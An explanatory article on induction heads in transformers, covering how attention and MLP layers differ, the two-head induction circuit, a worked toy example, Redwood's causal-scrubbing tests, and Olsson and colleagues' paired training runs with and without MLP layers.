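# Induction heads in transformers with and without MLP layers

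## Attention layers, MLP layers and induction heads

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. When a piece of text repeats, the head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict the same continuation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They found them in very small transformers that had attention layers but no multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. The language models in common use have both, and how much of the 2021 account applies to them depends on what each kind of layer does.

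### What a transformer computes

A language model receives a text split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at a position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when *p* is 1, 0.69 when *p* is one half, and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. A model that spread the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size Elhage and colleagues used, would have a loss of 10.8. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over a large amount of text.

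Each position has a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position. Each layer then computes something from the vectors and adds its result to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of replacing it, an early layer's contribution stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

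An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a position *i* and each position *j* up to and including *i*, a head does this:

1. It multiplies the vector at *i* by a learned matrix to get a query *qᵢ*, and the vector at each *j* by two other learned matrices to get a key *kⱼ* and a value *vⱼ*.
2. It takes the dot product of *qᵢ* with every *kⱼ* and passes the results through a softmax. The outcome is a set of attention weights *Aᵢⱼ*, all positive, which sum to one.
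3. It adds up the values in proportion to those weights, Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼvⱼ*, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at *i*.

A head attends to a token when the weight on that token is large. If the weight on a single earlier token is 0.9, the head's output at *i* is mostly a transformed copy of information from that token's vector. The queries and keys determine which token the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues call these two sets of weights the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and stress that one can study each separately.

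An MLP layer is simpler to write down. It multiplies a position's vector by a matrix that makes it longer (typically four times longer), applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the vector back to its old length. The entries of the long vector are the layer's neurons. The paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), gives the formula as

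FFN(*x*) = max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂,

with vectors of 512 numbers that the layer expands to 2,048. The only input is *x*, the vector at one position. The layer does the same thing at every position, and no other position appears in the formula.

Only attention moves information between positions. An MLP layer transforms the information already at a position, and can do so in ways that a head cannot. For example, a neuron can respond to two features only when both are present. But if the relevant word is fifty tokens back, an MLP layer can't use it until an attention head has moved information about it to the current position.

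### Prefix matching and copying

Both Anthropic papers on induction heads use the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel as a test text. It begins with "Mr and Mrs Dursley", and a few sentences later comes "Mrs Dursley was thin and blonde". The model's tokenizer splits the surname into pieces, the first of which is "D". At the second "Mrs", an induction head attends to the "D" that followed the first "Mrs" and raises the logit of "D" as the next token. At the next position, the head does the same for the token that followed "D" last time. It can reproduce the whole surname this way, or a whole sentence.

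Induction works even if the model learned nothing about the Dursleys in training, because the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] applies to any tokens A and B. By contrast, a model completes "Barack" with "Obama" using facts that training stored in its weights. This is called in-weights learning, and it works only for names that were common in the training text.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a definition that anyone can test on a given head. On a sequence of random tokens that repeats, an induction head shows two properties:

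- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Some heads match on several preceding tokens and not just one.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

An attention head must both match prefixes and copy to count as an induction head. In their models of more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have a negative copying score, so these heads do not qualify.

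In ordinary text, a simpler head could look like an induction head by attending to any earlier token that would plausibly come next, whether or not that token had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The random tokens rule this out because random sequences have no plausible continuations, leaving repetition as the only cue.

Olsson and colleagues measure a head's prefix-matching score on sequences of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times after a start marker. The score is the average attention weight the head places on the tokens an induction head would attend to, averaged over ten such sequences. A head that attended only to those tokens would score 1. A separate copying score, from −1 to 1, compares how much the head's output raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises the logits of the other tokens in the sample.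 Real heads fall along a continuum on both scores, although some score far above chance.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour alone because analysing the weights directly becomes much more complicated in large models with MLP layers. In the small attention-only models, the behaviour comes from a pair of heads called the induction circuit: a previous-token head, which copies information about each token into the position after it, and an induction head in a later layer. A head in another model could meet the definition through a different mechanism. They also report evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, has a second mechanism that relies on the model's encoding of token positions. So finding induction heads in a model with MLP layers does not yet establish that they use the same circuit as the small models.

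### In-context learning and the phase change

A language model has lower loss at the five-hundredth token of a text than at the fiftieth, because it has had more chance to pick up the subject, the style and the names. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a given model's loss falls roughly as a power of the position in the context. This is partly a property of language, since taking more of the preceding text into account cannot increase the uncertainty about the next token, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes. But a model needs mechanisms for using the earlier text to benefit from it. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean this decrease in loss later in the context.

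Many other authors use "in-context learning" more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model is tested on completing a new one. Repeating a pattern from the prompt helps with both kinds of in-context learning, but the heads responsible need not be the same. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot tasks in the language model GPT-J. Some were induction heads by the prefix-matching score, while others had the same attention pattern on few-shot prompts but not on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which covers models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, also treats induction heads and function-vector heads (heads whose output carries a representation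 of the task in the prompt) as distinct but correlated mechanisms. Evidence that induction heads lower the loss late in a text is therefore weak evidence about how a model learns a translation task from examples.

Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss-based sense because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they acknowledge that it isolates no particular behaviour. Their in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. Token 500 is near the end of their 512-token passages, and by token 50 a text's language and type are usually clear. They call the choice of positions somewhat arbitrary and report that other positions lead to the same conclusions. The score is negative for any model that benefits from context, although the paper reverses the subtraction at one point. A larger magnitude means more learning from context.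 A magnitude of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Because the score is a difference, it does not change when a model's loss falls by the same amount at both positions, even though the model has become a better predictor.

Olsson and colleagues found that in every model with more than one layer, this score jumped within a short window early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same window. They call this the phase change. In large models it comes perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

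In the Harry Potter paragraph, "Mrs Potter" first appears after "Mrs" has twice been followed by "Dursley". During the phase change, the model's loss on "Potter" rises because the model now predicts another "D". Its loss on the last piece of "The Dursleys", a phrase that has occurred before, falls sharply. A newly formed induction head would produce both changes, though Olsson and colleagues offer this single passage only as an illustration.

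The phase change is unusual because it is visible as a bump in the average training loss, which requires a change on a great many tokens at once. Its abruptness alone is not unusual, since Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than a hundred training runs and found that models learn single tokens in short, localized transitions, even where the average loss follows a smooth curve.

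### Why the first analysis left out MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers partly because attention heads posed problems that earlier work on image-recognition networks had not faced, and these were easier to treat in isolation. They had also had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far". They found it hard to form hypotheses about the neurons, except for some very early in the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called the omission a major weakness of their work, and Chris Olah, a co-author, still called it the paper's biggest weakness in a February 2023 comment.

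Without MLP layers, a transformer's logits are a linear function of its input tokens if the attention weights are held fixed at the values recorded on some text (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization). One can then split the logits into a sum of contributions, one for each path through the heads. An MLP layer breaks this linearity because its nonlinear function makes the effect of one head's output depend on what else is in the vector at that position.

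If the residual stream has *d* numbers per position, the four matrices of a standard attention layer hold about 4*d*² weights in total, and the two matrices of an MLP layer with the usual fourfold expansion hold 8*d*². MLP layers therefore hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that less than the remaining third can be understood without the MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

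They still expected part of their account to carry over. MLP layers, like attention layers, add their output to the residual stream, so a head can still use what a head in an earlier layer put there, even with an MLP layer in between. The old circuit is therefore possible in a normal transformer, but this does not show that training produces it. Three questions remain. Does the same circuit form when MLP layers are present, with a previous-token head feeding an induction head in a later layer? Does it form at the same stage of training and through the same steps? And do the induction heads contribute as much, or do MLP layers take over some of what the heads did alone?

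Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational for large models.

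## How the circuit works in a two-layer attention-only model

Elhage and colleagues wrote down everything that attention-only transformers with zero, one and two layers can compute, which shows why the induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. Most of their models had 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per position in the residual stream.

### A transformer as a sum of paths

Of a head's four matrices, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O both act on one position's vector at a time, so one can merge them into a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. If xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j, the head's output at position i is

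h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues write the head's output at all positions as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x. The symbol ⊗ means that the attention pattern A mixes positions, while W_O W_V transforms each vector separately. The query and key matrices also combine into a single matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Before the softmax, the score for position i attending to position j is xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ.

The simplest transformer has no layers. Let tᵢ be the token at position i, written as a one-hot vector (1 in the entry for that token and 0 everywhere else). An embedding matrix W_E maps tᵢ to a residual-stream vector, and an unembedding matrix W_U maps that vector to logits, so the logits are W_U W_E tᵢ. Because the logits depend only on the current token, the model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another in the training text.

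Adding one attention layer adds the heads' outputs to the vector before the unembedding. Multiplying everything out gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term is one route from an input token to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips every head and can still only contribute bigram statistics. Every other term goes through a single head h. The equation leaves out layer normalization, whose rescaling varies by position.

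Each head can now be described by two matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entries of W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E give the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens, and the entries of W_U W_OV W_E give how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a very large linear regression, because the algorithm is fully understood but too large for anyone to hold in mind.

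### Why one attention layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a head's two matrices together encode rules of the form "if the current token is Y and X occurred somewhere earlier, raise the probability of Z." Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams. Many of them copy, with Z equal or similar to X. In one of the one-layer models they studied, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied. These heads attend to tokens from earlier in the context that often follow the current token in ordinary text, and make them more likely.

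These rules are crude because one matrix links X with Y and the other links X with Z, but neither links all three tokens. So a head that makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in the weights of trained heads.

Induction is impossible in a one-layer model for a more basic reason. In the texts A B D C A and D B A C A, the right continuation is the token that followed the earlier A, which is B in the first text and C in the second. Both texts have B at position 2, C at position 4 and A at position 5. In a one-layer model, the score a head gives one token when attending from another depends only on the two tokens and their positions. The scores on B and C are therefore the same in both texts, and every head divides its attention between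 B and C in the same ratio. The two texts differ in the token before B, but the key at B contains no information about that token.

A one-layer model can imitate induction for particular words. The tokenizer that Elhage and colleagues used has a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it, as after an opening quotation mark. Some one-layer heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". But the model has to learn this separately for each name, and it can't do so for tokens that never appeared together in training.

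Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that a single attention layer could express an induction head, which normally requires keys containing information about the preceding token. A one-layer model with this architecture went through the phase change, but an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not.

### K-composition

In an ordinary transformer, the information about the preceding token has to come from a head in an earlier layer. Suppose one first-layer head always attends to the position before the current one. It adds W_OV^prev W_E tⱼ₋₁, a transformed copy of the previous token's embedding, to the vector at position j. The second layer then computes its keys at position j from a vector that contains information about the tokens at both j and j − 1.

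The attention score of a second-layer head is still a product of a query vector, W_QK and a key vector, and one can expand it in the same way as the logits. One of the resulting terms is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) tⱼ₋₁.

The matrix in brackets, which Elhage and colleagues call W, compares the current token with the token before position j. If W has large values where the two tokens are the same and small values elsewhere, the head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues use the term K-composition for a later head building its keys from what an earlier head wrote. They write the whole term as Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W. Id, the identity, means that nothing has moved on the query side, and A^prev means that the key-side information has moved by one position.

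The head then copies through its OV circuit, which uses the token at position j itself to determine what the head promotes. The token before position j determines where the head attends, and Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token is "quite irrelevant" to this.

Heads can also combine in two other ways. In Q-composition, an earlier head changes the later head's queries. In V-composition, it changes the values, so the pair acts like one additional head that moves information in two hops. These pairs add further terms to the logits. With 12 heads in each layer, a two-layer model has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through a pair.

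Elhage and colleagues tested whether the pairs of heads mattered in a trained model. They recorded all the attention patterns in a normal run and kept them fixed in the later runs. In a second run, they removed every head's output from the residual stream, leaving only the direct path, but saved what each head would have written. In a third run, they put the saved outputs back, which restored the single-head paths but not the pairs. The pairs made little difference to the loss, and among the single-head paths, the ones through the second layer were most worth studying. This experiment can't detect K-composition or Q-composition, because fixing the attention patterns preserves their effects.

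Elhage and colleagues looked for composition between heads by multiplying the relevant matrices of each pair and measuring the size of the product relative to its factors. A large relative size means that the later head takes its input from the part of the residual stream where the earlier head writes. Their original figure showed strong composition of only one kind, K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads.

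The figure was partly wrong because a bug in their software had filtered out other kinds of composition. Olah later published a correction. K-composition with the previous-token head was as important as first reported, but two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

### A worked example

A tiny hand-built model that does induction needs a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and nine numbers at each position. The first three hold the current token as a one-hot vector, the next three are reserved for the previous token, and the last three are for the output. Given the text A B C A, the model has to predict the next token.

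The first-layer head attends only to the preceding position and copies that position's current-token block into the previous-token block. Position 1 has no predecessor, so its previous-token block stays at zero. The second-layer head takes its query from the current-token block at position 4, which contains A, and its keys from the previous-token blocks. The attention score is 4 where the query and key match and 0 elsewhere.

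| Position | Token | Current-token block | Previous-token block | Match score | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.7% |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 4 | 94.8% |
| 3 | C | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.7% |
| 4 | A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.7% |

The softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or about 95%. The head then copies the current-token blocks into the output block in proportion to these weights. If the copying matrix multiplies them by 5, the logits are 4.74 for B, 0.17 for A and 0.09 for C, and the model assigns B a probability of 98%. Relabelling the tokens would not change the calculation, since no matrix entry is specific to a particular pair of tokens.

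A score of 4 works here because the text is short. In a text of 500 tokens with one match, the same score would put only about 10% of the attention on the right position, and reaching 95% would take a score of about 9.2. If A had occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by C, the two positions would get equal weight and the model would favour both continuations equally. If there is no match, the toy head spreads its attention evenly over the text, whereas the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of every text and do nothing.

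Trained models do not have such neat blocks, but they come closer than one might expect. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, described the heads in Redwood's two-layer models in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In these models, the previous-token head copies information into a new subspace of the residual stream, which serves as the separate block. The induction head's QK matrix then maps it back to the usual token embedding, where the comparison takes place.

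The example assumes that the first head can locate the previous position. The models of Elhage and colleagues add a position vector only to the inputs of the query and key matrices. These vectors consist of sine waves, and shifting the position by one applies a fixed rotation to the vector, so a head can learn a W_QK that matches each position with the one before it. Because position never enters the residual stream, these models can't use the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues found in GPT-2.

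### Eigenvalue tests for matching and copying

In the toy model, both matrices clearly match each token with itself. In a trained model the matrices have billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize in a single number whether a matrix maps tokens to themselves. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. For the OV circuit, M is W_U W_OV W_E and v is a weighted combination of tokens. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same tokens.

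A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, whereas a copying matrix should have mostly positive ones. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values measures this difference. It is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix. The same test applies to W, the K-composition term of the QK circuit, where positive eigenvalues indicate that the head attends to positions where the preceding token resembles the current one. In the toy model, the ratio is 1 for both matrices, because the copying matrix is 5 times the identity and W is 4 times the identity.

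When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of their two-layer model on these two scales, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both scores are high. They had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the finding was circular. That choice did not guarantee high scores, because strong K-composition only means that W is large. Its eigenvalues could have had either sign, and the OV circuits did not have to copy.

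Positive eigenvalues are only evidence of copying on average. The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its second diagonal entry is −1, so the second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are possible and that they had no fully satisfactory definition of a copying matrix. They relied on the test because it agreed with what they saw when they inspected the weights by hand.

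Olsson and colleagues found that in small attention-only models, a head's prefix-matching and copying scores on random tokens correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, which require no text. In these models, the heads that meet the behavioural definition of an induction head are therefore largely the same heads that implement the mechanism.

### One head per layer is enough

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in models with a dozen heads per layer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, proved that it needs only one. They first define induction as a mathematical function. For a text of L tokens, represented as vectors x₁ to x_L, the function returns a weighted average of the earlier tokens,

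IH₂(X) = Σₛ xₛ · softmax(x_Lᵀ W⋆ xₛ₋₁),

with s running from 2 to L − 1. Each token xₛ gets a weight that depends on how well its predecessor xₛ₋₁ matches the last token x_L. The matrix W⋆ sets what counts as a match and how sharply the weights concentrate on the best ones. If several predecessors match equally well, their successors share the weight.

By Theorem 3.1, for any such function there is a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLP layers, whose output at the last position differs from IH₂ by at most C·e⁻ᵖ, whatever the length of the text. Its residual stream needs only twice as many dimensions as the token vectors. The first head ignores the content of the text and lowers a position's attention score by p for every step further back. When p is 5, more than 99% of its attention goes to the previous token.

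The proof uses essentially the same construction as the worked example. The first layer copies the preceding token into the empty second half of each vector. The second layer compares the last token with those second halves and copies from the first halves, without using position. The theorem describes C as an absolute constant, but in the proof it grows with the size of the entries of W⋆. This makes sense because large match scores amplify small errors in what the previous-token head copied, so sharper matching requires a sharper previous-token head.

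Wang and colleagues assume a particular way of encoding position and say the result may be difficult to extend to the popular rotary method. A second theorem in their paper covers matches on several preceding tokens, and its construction uses more heads in the first layer.

Theorem 3.1 shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) trains an attention-only model of the same size, two layers with one head each, on a synthetic task that a model can solve only by moving information in two steps. A model that solves this task must have an induction head. Training on ordinary text does not impose this requirement, and a model with more heads could use other solutions.

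### How much of a trained model the circuit explains

The most direct tests of the circuit come from Redwood Research. Scherlis reported that induction heads reliably appear in two-layer attention-only transformers, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To test whether these heads do what the theory predicts, he and his colleagues replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones. They measured how much the loss rose when they removed a head, then how much of that rise disappeared when they put the head back with its idealised pattern.

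For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, an idealised pattern that attends only to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Including matches on two preceding tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], added a further 10%. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's effect comes from attention patterns that neither rule covers. Scherlis mentions that the OV circuit also fuzzily matches words with similar meanings, which an exact rule for attention can't capture.

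Redwood's study *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested where induction heads get their information in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. One first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token, and two second-layer heads did induction. Causal scrubbing starts from a claim about which paths through the model matter. The researchers leave those paths alone and feed every other path activations from a different, randomly chosen text. If the claim is right, the loss should hardly change.

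They measured the loss on predictions that follow certain tokens, chosen because induction helps more than bigram statistics after them. The loss was 0.160 for the intact model and 0.213 when both induction heads ran on the wrong text. The scores below give the share of this 0.053 increase that was recovered in the test of each hypothesis.

| What the induction heads depend on, according to the hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
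|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard circuit: token embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real patterns of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

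The standard circuit restored only 35%. In every row, the last figure is close to the product of the other three, so the errors in the queries, keys and values seem to compound roughly independently. In the standard circuit, the largest error by far is in the queries. Several first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token or to earlier copies of it, and each adds its own transformed version of that token to the residual stream, whereas the theory assumes that the query contains only the current token's embedding. The induction heads had evidently adapted to the sum. They still match on token identity, but it reaches them by more routes than the standard circuit includes.

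The last row comes close to the full model partly because it leaves four first-layer heads unchanged. The researchers therefore looked for a more specific description of what these heads do. Treating the three same-token heads as if they always attended to the current token restored 86%. The previous-token head has regular exceptions. After "a" or "an" it attends two tokens back, at a full stop it often attends to the full stop itself, and in "I've" it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". Adding a crude rule that only separates such cases from typical ones raised the total to 89%.

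The 79% for the keys and Scherlis's 99% come from experiments that changed different things. Scherlis idealised the pattern of the previous-token head and left every other head's contribution to the keys in place, whereas causal scrubbing removed those contributions. Together, the results suggest that nearly all of the previous-token head's effect on the loss comes from copying the previous token, and that the induction heads also use keys from elsewhere.

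*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), another Redwood paper, repeated the exercise on a model of the same design with a stricter measure. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so a hypothesis that makes some predictions better and others worse can get a good score because the errors cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead averaged the absolute differences in loss on individual tokens. They also included all of the first 300 tokens of each text, not only those where induction was likely to help. By this measure, the standard circuit explained 28.2% of what the induction heads do. Allowing all the first-layer heads to pass on the token at the relevant position raised this to 48.6%.

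That change helped the queries and values a great deal but barely helped the keys, which went from about 53% to 56%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the keys contain useful information from further back than the previous token. This agrees with the corrected figure of Elhage and colleagues, in which some induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Part of the remainder may be unrelated to induction, since the causal-scrubbing researchers expected their two heads to be doing other things as well.

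Extra parts also appear in models that learn only induction. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines two five-layer transformers trained on a version of the task that requires following two links in a row. An automated search removed components one at a time for as long as the model kept working. In both models, the remaining components included the four that the theory predicts, one of which is a previous-token head. One model also kept three further components that improved its accuracy, and the other kept one.

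## The same models trained with and without MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction circuit in models without MLP layers, and Redwood's detailed tests also used such models. Olsson and colleagues compared the two kinds directly by training one series of small transformers with only attention layers and another with MLP layers as well, keeping the depth, width and training text the same. In both series, induction heads formed early in training, and the loss on tokens late in a text fell at the same time. However, the heads were at different depths in the two series, and two of the models with MLP layers behaved oddly. A single training run of each is not enough to determine why.

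### The training runs

Each series has six models, with one to six layers. All twelve models have a 768-dimensional residual stream and 12 heads per layer, so the deepest have 72 heads. Olsson and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a snapshot every 50 steps. The 200 snapshots are about 50 million tokens apart, so an event lasting two billion tokens spans about 40 of them. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each of their larger models.

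The training text consisted of filtered web pages, internet books and several smaller sources, and about 10% of it was Python code. No model saw the same text twice. All the models saw the same passages in the same order, so the text can't account for a difference within a pair. But a stretch of unusual text would have affected every model at the same moment, which could make their training histories look more alike than they otherwise would. As a check on the data, Olsson and colleagues also trained small models of both kinds on internet books alone, and the phase change developed in the same way.

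They ran every snapshot on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and recorded the loss on every token. From these losses they computed the in-context learning score at 200 points in training. They also computed the prefix-matching score of every head at each of these points, then removed heads one at a time and recorded how the losses changed.

### What the two series have in common

The one-layer models never went through a phase change, with or without an MLP layer. They formed no induction heads, developed little in-context learning, and had no bump in their loss curves. Adding an MLP layer to a one-layer model doesn't change this because a standard transformer applies the MLP layer after the attention layer, when the heads have already computed their keys.

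In every model with two or more layers, the in-context learning score started below 0.15 nats, rose to roughly 0.4 nats within a short window, and stayed there for the rest of training. Before the window, loss largely stopped improving after about the fiftieth token of a text, but after the window it kept falling past that point. Olsson and colleagues say that over 75% of the final score forms in the window, which implies a starting value below 0.1 if the final one is 0.4.

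In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads jumped and the training loss showed a bump, the only stretch of training where the loss curve becomes steeper. At least among the small models, the deeper models' loss curves also seem to first separate from that of a one-layer model at this point. The extra layers therefore appear to help little until induction heads form.

Olsson and colleagues also compared what the models predict. For each snapshot, they combined the losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different passage, into one vector. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to plot the snapshots of all twelve models on the same two axes. Each model follows a path across the plot as it trains. The paths of models with more than one layer turn sharply during the phase change, and models with and without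 MLP layers follow similar paths.

The models' outputs provide some of the best evidence that the same event happens in both series. Similar paths mean that the losses on particular tokens changed in similar ways, whereas two models with equal average losses could make very different predictions. But the plot's two axes capture only the largest differences between snapshots, so MLP layers could have altered the predictions in directions the plot leaves out.

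### Whether the heads use the same circuit

The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so heads that score high in both series may still work differently. Olsson and colleagues tracked one measure based on the weights. It uses the matrix W from the K-composition term, which compares the current token with the token before the attended position. For each head, they computed W for every head in an earlier layer, then summed these matrices, weighting each by how much the earlier head attends to the previous token. They took the trace of the sum, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. A large positive trace means that the head can match prefixes using what previous-token heads wrote, as the attention-only account predicts.

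They computed this trace for both series throughout training. The formula covers only one route, from the token embeddings through a previous-token head to the later head's keys, and has no term for MLP outputs. With MLP layers present, a large trace is therefore good evidence for the standard circuit, but a small trace would be ambiguous, because the head might be matching on information that passed through an MLP layer.

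They checked that the trace agrees with the prefix-matching score only in the small attention-only models. For the series with MLP layers, they describe the results overall as "essentially the same", but say they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in such models. The paired runs therefore give strong evidence that the behaviour is the same, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is the same.

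### Where the heads form

In the attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer. In a two-layer model they can only form there, because the previous-token head has to come first. In a six-layer model they form in the sixth layer, although they could form in any layer from the second onwards and their output would still reach the logits through the residual stream.

Olsson and colleagues do not explain this, but the last layer has an advantage because a head there can build its keys and queries from the output of every earlier head. Being in the last layer also has little downside, because without MLP layers only other attention heads could use an induction head's output.

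By the time the models with MLP layers have five or six layers, most of their induction heads have moved to the second-to-last layer. A head in the fifth of six layers has two MLP layers and one attention layer after it that can process its output. The need for an MLP layer to process that output would not be enough to explain the move, because a head in the last layer already has one MLP layer after it. Later layers might need more than one step to process the output, or the last layer's heads might be more useful for something else. The paired runs do not distinguish between these possibilities.

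The evidence for the shift in where induction heads form comes from two models, each trained once. The shift is probably not just chance, because it fits the results for the larger models in the same paper, where induction heads form even earlier relative to the model's depth.

It does not conflict with the two-head circuit either, because a previous-token head can still precede an induction head in the fifth layer. But it does change the induction head's input. In a six-layer model with MLPs, four MLP layers act before the fifth attention layer, so the vectors that an induction head there compares may already contain a good deal of information besides the tokens' embeddings.

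### Models that do not fit

Most of the differences that Olsson and colleagues could not explain appeared when they removed heads. They replaced one head's output with zeros while keeping all the attention patterns from the normal run. They then measured the change in the in-context learning score and how closely the changes in loss on individual tokens resembled the phase change in reverse. In a typical model, a few heads, mostly induction heads, have large effects on these measures, and the rest have small ones.

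The effects in the four-layer model with MLP layers are "nowhere near as 'peaky'" as those in any other model, so no small group of heads stands out as clearly. In-context learning in this model could depend on more heads that each contribute a little, or on a few heads that do similar things and compensate when one is missing. Removing heads one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

The training loss of the six-layer model with MLP layers spikes. Based on the in-context learning score, the model also appears to learn more from context when one of its induction heads is removed, and less when any of the others is. Olsson and colleagues do not explain either result.

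They suggest an explanation for a similar effect in the attention-only models, where removing most of the heads that are not induction heads also raises the score. A model can predict some tokens either from the context or by ordinary means, such as common word sequences. If a head that serves ordinary prediction is missing, the context can improve the model's predictions more. The lone head in the six-layer model may have the same explanation. It passes the test on random tokens, but on real text it might mainly help with ordinary prediction, though nobody has tested this.

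The six-layer attention-only model also has an unexplained head. It develops in the second half of training and is not an induction head, yet removing it looks much like undoing the phase change. Both six-layer models therefore have an unexplained head, but they also have the most heads, and so the most chances for an unusual one to form. The series with MLP layers has slightly more oddities, but I would need several runs of each model to conclude anything from that.

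### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For each kind of evidence, the table gives the rating for "some" before the slash and the rating for "most" after it. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
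|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together (correlational) | medium / medium | medium / medium | medium / medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together (interventional) | medium / medium | medium / medium | weak / weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning (causal) | strong / strong | strong / medium | – / – |
| Knowledge of how the heads work (mechanistic) | strong / weak | strong / – | medium / – |
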